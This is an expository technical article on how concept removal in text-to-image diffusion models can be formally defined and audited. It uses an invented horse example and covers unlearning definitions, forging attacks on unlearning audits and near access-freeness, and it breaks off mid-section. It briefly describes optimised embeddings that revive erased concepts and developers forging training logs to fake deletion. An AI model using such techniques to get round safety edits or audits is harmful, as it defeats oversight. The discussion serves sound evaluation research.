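# Formal definitions of concept removal for text-to-image models

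## What a definition of concept removal has to specify

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt. Developers train these models on captioned images from the web, and *VisualErase* (2026) points out that the collections are so large that exhaustive filtering remains difficult. The trained models can therefore reproduce copyrighted artistic styles, recognisable people and explicit content. Concept erasure is the attempt to remove one concept from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. The concept may be an object, a style, a person or a category like nudity. The original model is called the base model, and the modified one is called the erased model.

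Kim and Qi (2025) list 26 methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, but there is little agreement on what would count as success. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and concede that in many cases nobody has worked out what an ideal method should do.

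### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion, the open model that much of this research edits, has three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small array of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns latents back into images. A text encoder, usually taken from CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), turns the prompt into a list of vectors, called the text embedding. The third part, a denoising network, is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to the latent of a real image, given the noisy latent and the embedding of the image's caption.

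Generation works in reverse, beginning with an array of pure Gaussian noise called the starting noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise in the array and the sampler subtracts part of that estimate from the array. This often repeats for 50 rounds, after which the decoder turns the result into an image. The prompt influences every round through the network's cross-attention layers. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes these layers as matching queries computed from the noisy latent against keys and values computed from the words of the prompt.

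One further device, guidance, strengthens the prompt's pull. At each step $t$ the network makes two noise predictions for the current latent $z_t$, one with the text embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)].$$

The scale $s$ multiplies the difference the prompt makes, and is commonly set to 7.5. Several erasure methods work by modifying this term.

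The same prompt gives a different image when the starting noise changes, so any definition of concept removal has to account for how often a model draws a concept, such as horses. The concept rate is the probability that an image generated from a given input shows the concept, according to some detector. A definition also has to account for prompts that can produce the concept without naming it. A named prompt contains the concept's name, while an indirect prompt, such as "a jockey at a racetrack", omits it and describes a setting in which horses usually appear.

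### The families of erasure methods

- Output filters leave the model untouched and run a detector over each finished image, withholding whatever it flags.
- Inference-time steering also leaves the weights alone but alters generation as it runs: Safe Latent Diffusion changes the guidance term, and SAFREE shifts the prompt's embedding away from directions associated with the concept.
- Closed-form weight edits compute new cross-attention matrices directly, without iterative training, so that the concept's name produces the response that some other word used to produce; UCE does this, and RECE adds a search for embeddings that still bring the concept back and edits those away too.
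- Fine-tuning continues training towards a new goal: ESD trains the network with negative guidance, away from the concept, while concept ablation maps the concept onto a more general one.
- Adversarially trained fine-tuning, as in AdvUnlearn and STEREO, searches for inputs that revive the concept and trains the model to resist them.
- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the concept, lowering the likelihood that the model assigns to it.
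- Retraining on filtered data starts from scratch without the images that a detector flagged, which is expensive and, according to *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), often leaves residues of the unwanted concept anyway.

Lu and colleagues also distinguish avoidance, where a method steers the model away from a concept it can still produce, from destruction, where the model loses the ability to produce it.

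None of these procedures defines concept removal. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes many of them as minimising a sum of two terms. The first measures how far the edited model's behaviour on the target concept is from the original model's behaviour on a chosen substitute, called the anchor. The second, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, measures how far the edited model's behaviour on all other concepts has moved from the original's. The sum balances removal against damage to other concepts, but it doesn't specify when the target concept counts as removed, so a model edited to remove horses can minimise it and still draw them.

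### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The concept is "horse", the model is used with only four prompts, and the entries under each model are concept rates. Each rate is an average over repeated training runs because training is random.

| Prompt | Share of use | Base model | Erased model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a horse" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "a jockey at a racetrack" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
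| "a donkey" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| "a castle" | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The retrained reference is a model trained by the same procedure on the same data minus the full concept set, which is every training image that shows a horse, whether or not anyone has listed it. Its rate for "a horse" is still 0.10. The training data still contain donkeys and zebras, and a pretrained text encoder still places the word "horse" near those animals. The model therefore generates horse-like animals, and an imperfect detector mistakes some of them for horses. Such mistakes also explain the rate of 0.05 for "a donkey". Actual filtered retraining would probably do worse than this idealised reference, because the filter would also miss some horses.

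### Five things to fix

A definition of concept removal has to specify the detector for the concept, the inputs on which the erased model must pass, how results on those inputs combine into one score, what that score is compared against, and what removal must leave unchanged. Changing any one of these can change whether the same erased model meets the definition.

A definition has to specify a detector that decides whether an image shows the concept, though this is easily overlooked. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define forgetting as $M_u(t)\cap M(t)=\emptyset$, meaning that for every target prompt $t$, the unlearned model $M_u$ and the original model $M$ have no output images in common. Taken literally, this allows the unlearned model to keep generating horses for the prompt "a horse", as long as the original model would never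 have generated those same images. In practice, Liu and colleagues therefore use trained classifiers to decide whether an image shows the concept.

The settings of those classifiers are part of the definition. Much of the work on nudity uses the NudeNet detector, but with different thresholds. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a score of 0.45 for any exposed body part. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 on any of four explicit labels. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset false alarms at lower thresholds. An image whose highest score is 0.6 can therefore count as a failure of erasure in the first paper and a success in the other two.

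Detector errors also limit how low a measured rate of concept appearance can be. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested their CLIP-based classifier on labelled images and found that it recognised 99% of horses and wrongly reported a horse in 1.25% of 400 pictures without one. At that error rate, a model that never draws a horse would still fail a test that allows horses in at most 1% of images. The 400 pictures showed dogs, cats, bears and castles but no donkeys or zebras, so the false positive rate is probably higher on the images that matter most, those that resemble horses. The classifier also missed one dog in ten. Wang and colleagues' theory assumes an ideal detector, or oracle, and they note that their result holds relative to whichever detector one fixes. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves the problem of detector errors to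 whoever runs the test.

The permitted inputs make a still larger difference. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a concept as removed if, for every prompt containing it, a recognition model does not find it in the image. If "containing the concept" means containing its name, the invented erased model is tested only on "a horse", where its rate is 0.02, and its rate of 0.45 on the jockey prompt is not counted. Real models show a similar gap. After Wang and colleagues erased "horse" with AdvUnlearn, their classifier still found a horse in 2.5% of images from prompts that named it and in 23% of images from indirect prompts. The base model's figure on the indirect prompts was 75.5%. Inputs can also be optimised embeddings. Lu and colleagues found the erased concept in 4.4% of images when they gave UCE-edited models standard prompts, and in 71.2% when they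 optimised an embedding to bring it back.

Next comes the way of combining results. Kim and Qi describe the usual metric, the Erasure Success Rate, as an average over prompts of whether a classifier still finds the concept. (Despite the name it counts failures, so lower is better.) Wang and colleagues instead require the concept rate to stay under a bound $\varepsilon$ for every prompt, which is a condition on the maximum. Weighted by use, the erased model in the example has an average of

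$$0.02(0.02)+0.01(0.45)+0.02(0.04)+0.95(0)=0.0057,$$

compared with 0.026 for the base model. Its maximum is 0.45. A limit of 1% on the average passes it comfortably, though the jockey prompt, one use in a hundred, accounts for almost four fifths of the horses that get through. A limit of 1% on the maximum fails it, and fails the retrained reference as well.

An erased model's concept rate can be compared with a fixed ceiling chosen in advance or with the rate of a reference model. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) calls a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data the gold standard. The two standards can disagree about whether a lower rate is better. For "a horse", the erased model's rate of 0.02 is better than the reference's 0.10 if the goal is fewer horses, but it is a discrepancy of 0.08 if the goal is to match a model that never had horse pictures. Checking a ceiling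 requires only the erased model and a detector, while using a reference requires a second model that hardly anyone can afford to train. However, a reference avoids the risk of choosing a ceiling that even a model trained without horse pictures would exceed.

### Why preservation cannot be left out

A model that returns a blank image for every prompt has a concept rate of 0 everywhere. It therefore passes any fixed ceiling on the average or maximum rate, over named prompts or all prompts, even if the ceiling is zero. A better detector would not change this result, because the images really contain no horses. Under a definition made only of ceilings, this useless model ranks at least as high as any other.

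Switching to a reference does not automatically remove the difficulty. If the comparison covers only concept rates, the blank model is closer to the retrained reference than the erased model is. Its largest gap is 0.10, at "a horse", while the erased model's is 0.37, at the jockey prompt. The blank model fails only when the comparison covers the whole distribution of images, including castles. A definition with a fixed ceiling needs a separate preservation requirement that the erased model behave like the base model on everything else. George and colleagues say that a model that forgets successfully but degrades harmless images has replaced the forgetting problem with a retention problem, and does not approximate unlearning.

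Partial versions of the blank model exist. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, STEREO removed every detectable horse from images made with prompts that named horses. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on unrelated subjects to 27% of the base model's level, and on related animals such as donkeys and zebras to about 15%. On erasure alone, it was the best of the seven methods they compared for horses.

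The preservation requirement needs careful wording. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* requires that the recognition model still find every other concept when the prompt contains it. That rules out blank images, but a model that answered every request for a castle with the same castle would pass. It would also pass the test of Liu and colleagues, who require the unlearned model's images for each non-target prompt to form a subset of the original's. Their relaxed version sets a minimum similarity between the two sets of images, so it depends on the similarity measure. Averaging over use is risky here for the same reason as before. Zhang and colleagues found that concepts close to the target suffer substantially more damage than random unrelated ones. Donkeys are 2% of the example's traffic, so a model could ruin them completely and still preserve 98% of what people ask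 for.

For the jockey prompt, the horse should go, while the jockey and the racetrack should stay. A definition that sorts prompts into those to forget and those to preserve cannot require both. If the prompt is on the list to preserve, the model is rewarded for keeping the horse, because it appears in 60% of the base model's images for this prompt. If the prompt is on the list to forget, a blank image satisfies the definition. George and colleagues sort images instead of prompts. Their target is the distribution closest to the base model's among those that keep the expected evidence of the concept below a set bound. For the jockey prompt, this means making images with horses rarer and keeping the rest in their original proportions to one another.

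## Indistinguishable from a model trained without the concept

One definition of concept removal requires that nobody could tell the erased model apart from the retrained reference. Researchers developed this standard for privacy rather than image generation. European data protection law gives people a right to be forgotten, but when someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may already have trained a model on it. The company then needs the model it would have had without the data. Machine unlearning is the attempt to produce that model without repeating the whole training run.

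### The definition in two inequalities

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate the usual definition, which Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021. A procedure $U$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning for a training procedure $A$ if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S\subset D$ and every set of models $R$,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta,$$

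$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta.$$

$A(D)$ is the base model, and $A(D\setminus S)$ is a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set $S$. $U$ takes the base model, the forget set and the data, and returns an edited model. $R$ can be any collection of weight settings, such as all those that make a model draw a horse at least half the time when prompted with "a horse". The upper and lower inequalities prevent edited models from having weights in $R$ much more or much less often, respectively, than retrained ones.

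The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ one can be up to about 11% larger than the other, at $\varepsilon=1$ up to about 2.7 times as large, and at $\varepsilon=10$ up to about 22,000 times as large. The tolerance $\delta$ adds a small allowance for rare outcomes, where the ratio can be very large. If both tolerances are zero, the two distributions are identical.

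These probabilities describe repeated training runs, each of which ends with different weights. The definition therefore compares two populations of models, and only a procedure can satisfy it. A released model is one draw from its population, so inspecting it can't show that the procedure satisfies the definition, just as one toss can't show that a coin is fair.

The definition is very strict because $R$ can be anything. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that the bound applies to any test run on the unlearned model. One such test is to generate an image and give it to a horse detector, so concept rates averaged over training runs must obey the same two inequalities. The frequency of every kind of castle must obey them too. The definition therefore requires preservation and rules out the blank model. However, preservation is measured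 against the retrained reference instead of the base model. If training without horses made donkeys worse, the erased model would have to draw worse donkeys too. Other definitions also use a reference model but compare only the models' outputs or how quickly they relearn the concept.

### Untraining a list and unlearning a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this definition describes only the removal of listed examples, which they call untraining. They reserve "unlearning" for the removal of everything those examples represent. Their Definition 4.1 introduces $S^{\text{full}}\subset D$, the complete set of training examples that capture a behaviour or concept, and a forget set $S\subseteq S^{\text{full}}$ of representative examples. A procedure unlearns the concept if $U(A(D),S,D)$ is indistinguishable in distribution from $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$. They present this as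 a sketch and do not specify how to measure indistinguishability, but the two inequalities above can be used, with $S^{\text{full}}$ replacing $S$ in the reference.

The procedure receives $S$ but has to match a model trained without any of $S^{\text{full}}$, so it must generalise from the examples in $S$. If the forget set contains every example of the concept, untraining and unlearning are the same task.

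Untraining and unlearning differ most when untraining requires no change to the model. Suppose the data contain 10,000 ordinary horse photographs and the forget set lists 200 of them. A model trained on the other 9,800 would draw horses about as well. Returning the base model unchanged therefore untrains the 200 photographs almost perfectly, while its concept rate for "a horse" stays at 0.95. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this case using memorisation scores. An example's score is the probability that a model predicts it correctly after training on it, minus the same probability for models trained without it. When every example in the forget set has a very low score, leaving the model unchanged is a good solution to untraining, but unlearning the concept would still require a large modification.

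The distinction also affects how to interpret a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. If the attack can't detect the 200 photographs, that is evidence of untraining, but the model may still have everything it learned from the other 9,800. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues (2024), who found that unlearning algorithms that worked when given all the corrupted training data failed catastrophically when given only part of it.

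### The horse example

Concept removal requires the version with the full concept set. The next table compares the invented erased model with the retrained reference. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, which is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that would permit the difference if $\delta=0$.

| Prompt | Erased model | Retrained reference | Erased model draws | Smallest $\varepsilon$ |
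|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a horse" | 0.02 | 0.10 | too few horses | $\ln(0.10/0.02)\approx1.61$ |
| "a jockey at a racetrack" | 0.45 | 0.08 | too many horses | $\ln(0.45/0.08)\approx1.73$ |
| "a donkey" | 0.04 | 0.05 | slightly too few horses | $\ln(0.05/0.04)\approx0.22$ |
| "a castle" | 0 | 0 | the same | 0 |

At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, the erased model fails in both directions. Its rate on the jockey prompt could be at most $2.72\times0.08\approx0.22$, but it is 0.45. On "a horse", the reference's rate could be at most $2.72\times0.02\approx0.05$, but it is 0.10. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 1.73 would be enough to pass these four checks, but the definition also covers every other property of the models, so the true $\varepsilon$ could be far larger.

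Lowering the rate on the jockey prompt helps only up to a point. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the erased model's rate would have to lie between about 0.072 and 0.088. If a better method cut it to 0.001, the smallest permissible $\varepsilon$ would rise to $\ln(0.08/0.001)\approx4.4$, which is worse than the original failure. Penalizing a very low rate makes sense for privacy, where such a rate could reveal that someone had asked for a deletion, but much less sense for a developer who wants fewer horses or no nudity. The definition also requires the erased model to keep any ability to draw the concept that remains after retraining.

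### Who decides what the concept includes

This definition depends on the full concept set, which Triantafillou and colleagues concede may be impossible to specify in practice. A partial forget set doesn't identify the concept to remove, because the same examples can represent several concepts. Two hundred photographs of brown horses in fields, for instance, represent horses, brown horses and farm animals.

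A complete list of horse images would require many further decisions. Some pictures show a horse that the caption never mentions, and some captions mention a horse that isn't in the picture. Someone must also decide whether to include cartoons, carousel horses, statues and zebras. A street scene from 1890 may have a dozen horses in the background, but removing it also removes everything else it shows. Each decision changes the retrained reference, and therefore the verdict on the same erased model. Suppose that adding donkeys and zebras to the list lowered the reference's rate for "a horse" from 0.10 to 0.03. The erased model's discrepancy on that prompt would fall from 1.61 to $\ln(0.03/0.02)\approx0.41$, even though the model had not changed. But the new reference would also have lost the ability to draw donkeys, so an erased model that still drew them well would now fail.

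For some capabilities, there may be no sensible list of training examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a model can learn from almost any images, and they exclude such general capabilities from their definition. An artistic style could be an intermediate case. If a model that never saw a Van Gogh can still approximate his style from the brushwork of other painters, the definition permits the erased model to do the same.

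Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, replace the list with two probability distributions, $p_1$ for the material to forget and $p_2$ for the material to keep. They delete training examples until the distribution $p$ of the remaining data satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)\ge\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p)\le\beta.$$

(They write $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance called $\beta$ here.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over samples $x$ from $q$, so it is large when $p$ gives little probability to typical samples from $q$. The two conditions therefore keep the edited data far from the data to be removed and close to the data to be kept.

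For Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, Allouah and colleagues calculate the exact trade-off between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The smallest achievable $\beta$ is $(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{K})^2$ for any $\alpha\ge K$, where $K=\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$. If $p_1$ has mean 0, $p_2$ has mean 2 and both have variance 1, then $K=2$. Keeping exactly $p_2$ achieves $\alpha=2$ with $\beta=0$. Reaching $\alpha=4.5$ means moving the mean of the data to 3, further from the unwanted material than the wanted material is, which gives $\beta=0.5$. Unlike in the horse example, extra removal is not a failure in itself here and counts against the data only through the damage it does to $p_2$.

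Allouah and colleagues also tested the approach on cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs in ten classes. They ranked the cat pictures by how easily they could be distinguished from the other classes, deleted the half that were easiest to distinguish and retrained a classifier. The classifier still recognised some cats, but its accuracy on them halved. Random deletion had to remove 80% of the cats for the same effect. The criterion applies to the training data, so it can't assess an edit that changes only a model's weights. Someone also has to supply samples that represent the unwanted distribution.

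### Dependence on the training procedure

The retrained reference also depends on $A$, which covers every choice in training, including how Stable Diffusion's text encoder is obtained. If $A$ starts with a pretrained CLIP encoder, the reference keeps whatever CLIP learned from the horse pictures in its training data, but if $A$ includes training the encoder, those pictures need to be filtered too.

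Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a looser version of the definition, in which the unlearned model has to match the output of some reference procedure that uses only the retained data. That procedure need not be the original training procedure. This makes proofs easier, but a blank model again satisfies the definition, because an unlearning procedure that always returns the same blank model matches a reference procedure that does the same, with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$. The looser version therefore needs a separate preservation requirement.

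The order of training matters too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied models trained on the same datasets in different orders. They considered methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, such as gradient ascent, and they measured success by the average squared difference between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down. If $\Delta\theta_0$ is the initial difference between the weights of two such models, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent it becomes

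$$\Delta\theta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X,$$

where $X$ holds the $k$ forget examples and $\eta$ is the step size. With a single weight, one forget example $x=1$ and $\eta=0.05$, every step multiplies the difference by 1.1. Two models that start 0.2 apart are 23.5 apart after 50 steps. They can't both be close to one retrained model. Giving each order its own retrained model wouldn't solve this, because the distance between two fixed references stays constant while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing.

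Long runs of gradient ascent usually wreck a neural network, so Yu and colleagues also tested short ones. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models on the same four datasets in four orders, then unlearned one dataset in the same way each time. In the smallest Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent cut the average log probability of the target responses by 7.9 when that dataset had come first in training, but by only 0.18 when it had come last. These were language models, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that also use retained data. Still, the result suggests that gradient ascent on horse pictures can't be relied on to approximate retraining, because its effect may depend on the order in which the model saw its training data.

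### Whether anyone can check

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) objects that a model's weights don't reliably show which data produced them. Each step of ordinary training updates the weights using the average gradient over a batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore edit the log of a training run, replacing every batch that contained a deleted example with one that lacks it but produces nearly the same step. The paper calls this forging. The weights haven't changed, but the new log describes a plausible run that never used the deleted data.

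Large batches make forging easier. If gradients from individual examples have total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average lies more than $\tau$ from the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\tau^2)$. Two large batches from the same distribution will therefore probably have average gradients close to the mean and to each other. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, they could replace a step that used a chosen digit and reproduce the resulting weights with an error of around $10^{-6}$. They conclude that unlearning is meaningful only as a property of an algorithm, and that an auditor has to verify that the developer ran it.

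This objection is strong for single records but less certain for concepts. The theorem assumes that the original and substitute data come from the same distribution. Removing every horse makes the distributions different, and the experiment removed one digit at a time. However, horses make up a small part of most large batches, so each substitution might need to hide only a little. Nobody seems to have tried this for a whole concept. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also places limits on forging. It proves that the set of data points that reproduce an update within a tolerance $\tau$ shrinks like $\tau^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. A randomly drawn point is therefore extremely unlikely to be in this set, unless someone has engineered the data, as a dishonest developer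 might.

Two papers propose ways to make checking possible. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was done as claimed without revealing the data, and includes defences against two known forging attacks. Such a proof can show that a developer removed the listed images, but not that the list included every image of a horse. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and instead uses a test of statistical independence. Combined with a condition on the model's usefulness, this test recovers an approximate version of the original guarantee.

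An auditor with enough computing power can detect failed unlearning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly train a model on the retained data plus a random half of some candidate batches, run the unlearning procedure on that half, and then guess from the resulting model which batches were in that half. If unlearning worked well, their guesses would be no better than chance. If they are right too often, they can reject every value of $\varepsilon$ below some bound with 95% confidence. A low bound doesn't show that unlearning worked, because a better guessing method might have produced a higher one.

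On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, gradient ascent on randomly chosen forget images followed by fine-tuning on the rest gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of 79.5, and fine-tuning alone gave 81.5. An $\varepsilon$ of 80 permits probability ratios of about $10^{34}$, so these procedures offer no meaningful guarantee. Similar gradient ascent on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays gave a bound of only 0.17, so the outcome depends heavily on the setting. Each heuristic method needed 50 runs to calibrate the guesser and 10 more to test it. Few developers will train a large text-to-image model 60 times to check one edit, and this audit would cover only listed images rather than a concept.

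Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, found that comparing an edited model's weights with those of its public base model can reveal which concepts a developer erased. The two inequalities don't cover an observer who has both models. The finding doesn't show that the edited model can still draw the concept, or how far that model is from a retrained one.

### Why differential privacy does not help

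Differential privacy imposes a similar bound on training itself. In its pure form, adding or removing any one record changes the probability that training produces a model in any given set by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A model trained this way is therefore already indistinguishable, within this bound, from one trained without any given record, and needs no edit. The same guarantee does not extend to a whole concept.

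The guarantee weakens with every record removed. Removing $k$ records one at a time can change the probability by up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, so Triantafillou and colleagues give the standard bound for the whole group as $k\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, a strong guarantee for one image, and the retrained reference has a rate of 0.10 for "a horse". With $k$ horse images in the data, the upper inequality allows the original model a rate of up to $0.10\,e^{0.1k}$. A web-scale dataset contains far more than 24 such images, and at $k=24$ this limit already exceeds 1, so the guarantee is compatible with a model that draws a horse every time.

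A smaller $\varepsilon$ would only postpone the problem. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one record but still lets it learn what many records have in common, including a concept. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly argue that an ideally private model needs no change to untrain one example but needs a substantial change to unlearn the concept behind it.

### What can satisfy the definition

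Retraining with the entire concept set removed from the data satisfies the definition trivially, with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, because the erased model and the reference then come from the same procedure. If a filter misses some horse images, retraining produces the correct model for an incomplete concept set.

Any edit made after training needs a mathematical proof that it meets this definition, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues report that most existing proofs require a convex loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so training with and without the forget set leads to the bottoms of two nearby bowls. These proofs bound the distance between the two bottoms and add enough random noise to hide it. Another proof requires only that the loss have a unique minimum. A neural network's loss generally has neither property, and the path of training determines which of many possible solutions the network reaches.

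Only a handful of proofs cover more general losses. Koloskova and colleagues (2025) take noisy gradient steps while confining the weights to a ball of fixed radius, then fine-tune on the retained data. Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete adds calibrated noise at the end, and its analysis covers only training in which every step uses the entire dataset. Both methods did well in the audits, which used a small CIFAR-100 classifier. It is unclear whether a large image generator could still produce good images with the necessary noise added. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested Koloskova and colleagues' method at target values of $\varepsilon$ up to $10^5$ and found no violation, but a guarantee with $\varepsilon$ that large excludes practically nothing.

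A proof also guarantees nothing when its assumptions don't hold. One of the audited methods estimates the curvature of the loss to calculate how to change the weights, and its certificate assumes a convex loss. Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied it to their neural network, which violates that assumption, and obtained a lower bound of 142.5, the highest of any method they tested, including methods that claim no guarantee.

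Most erasure methods for text-to-image models don't attempt this kind of proof. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that researchers typically judge concept erasure in generative models by outputs, which doesn't by itself require matching the weights of a retrained model. A developer who adopted a certified method would still have to give it a forget set, because the certificate covers only the examples in that set. Certifying the removal of horses, for instance, would require first finding every example of a horse in the training data.

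## Outputs close to those of a model that never had access

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness, a definition that also uses a model trained without the unwanted material but compares only outputs, not weights. It limits how much more likely any output may be than under that model, but not how much less likely. They designed it for copyright. In American law, an owner who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A model without access therefore shows how much similarity would arise by chance.

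### The definition

For each protected work $C$, let $\mathrm{safe}_C$ be a model trained without access to $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every protected work $C$,

$$\max_y\ \log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)}\le k,$$

where $y$ ranges over the images that $p$ can produce. The tolerance $k$ is in bits. At $k=1$ no image can be more than twice as likely as under the safe model, and at $k=10$ no image can be more than 1,024 times as likely.

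The same limit applies to any set of images. The definition gives $p(y\mid x)\le 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)$ for each image, and adding this up over all the images in a set $E$ gives

$$p(E\mid x)\le 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x).$$

If $E$ contains every image substantially similar to $C$, the right-hand side should be tiny, because a model trained without $C$ would be very unlikely to reproduce it. The exception is a prompt that supplies the work itself, such as a request to print a text included in the prompt. The safe model would copy the text too, so the definition allows this copying.

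Vyas and colleagues also consider a weaker version that limits the average of this logarithm (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) instead of its maximum. The bound on sets of images then holds only if the logarithm is rarely far from its average, and it includes an extra error term.

A model whose weights encode its entire training set can satisfy either version, as long as it never outputs the protected works. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between a model that no longer encodes the works and one that only avoids generating them.

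Vyas and colleagues take $C$ to be a single work, and explicitly not an artist's collected output, because copyright doesn't protect style or ideas. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the American statute, which lists any "concept" among the things copyright does not cover. Concept removal is therefore outside the definition's original purpose. The natural way to adapt the definition is to use the retrained reference as the safe model and the set of all images showing a horse as $E$.

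### The horse example

The next table applies this substitution to the invented erased model, treating the concept rates as those of one particular erased model and one particular reference. The only outcome compared is whether an image shows a horse. The last column gives the previous section's two-sided comparison in bits.

| Prompt | Erased model | Retrained reference | Largest increase | Bits needed | Bits if two-sided |
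|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a horse" | 0.02 | 0.10 | no horse: 0.98/0.90 | 0.12 | 2.32 |
| "a jockey at a racetrack" | 0.45 | 0.08 | horse: 0.45/0.08 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| "a donkey" | 0.04 | 0.05 | no horse: 0.96/0.95 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| "a castle" | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The jockey prompt gives $\log_2(0.45/0.08)\approx2.49$ bits under either definition. On "a horse", the erased model draws fewer horses than the reference. The one-sided definition barely penalises this, because only images without horses become more likely, rising from 0.90 to 0.98. Cutting the jockey rate to 0.001 would lower the one-sided value for the jockey prompt to $\log_2(0.999/0.92)\approx0.12$ bits, although the two-sided definition penalises such a cut.

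These figures are minimums because the definition covers every set of images, not just horses. It therefore excludes most models that always return a blank image, since they give that image a probability of 1, vastly more than the reference does. Elkin-Koren and colleagues note that the definition can even exclude a model that always produces the same wholly original work.

Its protection of other content is still weak. A limit of one bit allows a model to drop half of what the reference produces for a prompt, since the remaining half then only doubles in probability. If 10% of the reference's pictures of "farm animals" show donkeys, removing every donkey uses only $\log_2(1/0.9)\approx0.15$ bits. A developer who wants to keep the donkeys would need a separate preservation requirement.

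A larger problem is that the reference produces horses too often for the bound to be useful at large $k$. The bound is useful for a copyrighted picture even when $k$ is in the hundreds, because the reference is so unlikely to produce that picture. For the jockey prompt, the reference produces a horse at a rate of 0.08, so any $k$ above $\log_2(1/0.08)\approx3.64$ permits a horse in every image. A guarantee for a concept needs a $k$ of a few bits at most.

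### Building a model from shards

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data into two halves, called shards, and training one model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. If each protected work appears only once in the data, one of the two models is safe for it. They then combine the models by taking the smaller probability for each image and rescaling:

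$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2).$$

$\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for that prompt. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Since $p$ never exceeds $q_1/Z$ or $q_2/Z$, it is near access-free on that prompt with $k_x=\log_2(1/Z(x))$, so the tolerance depends on how much the two models' probabilities differ.

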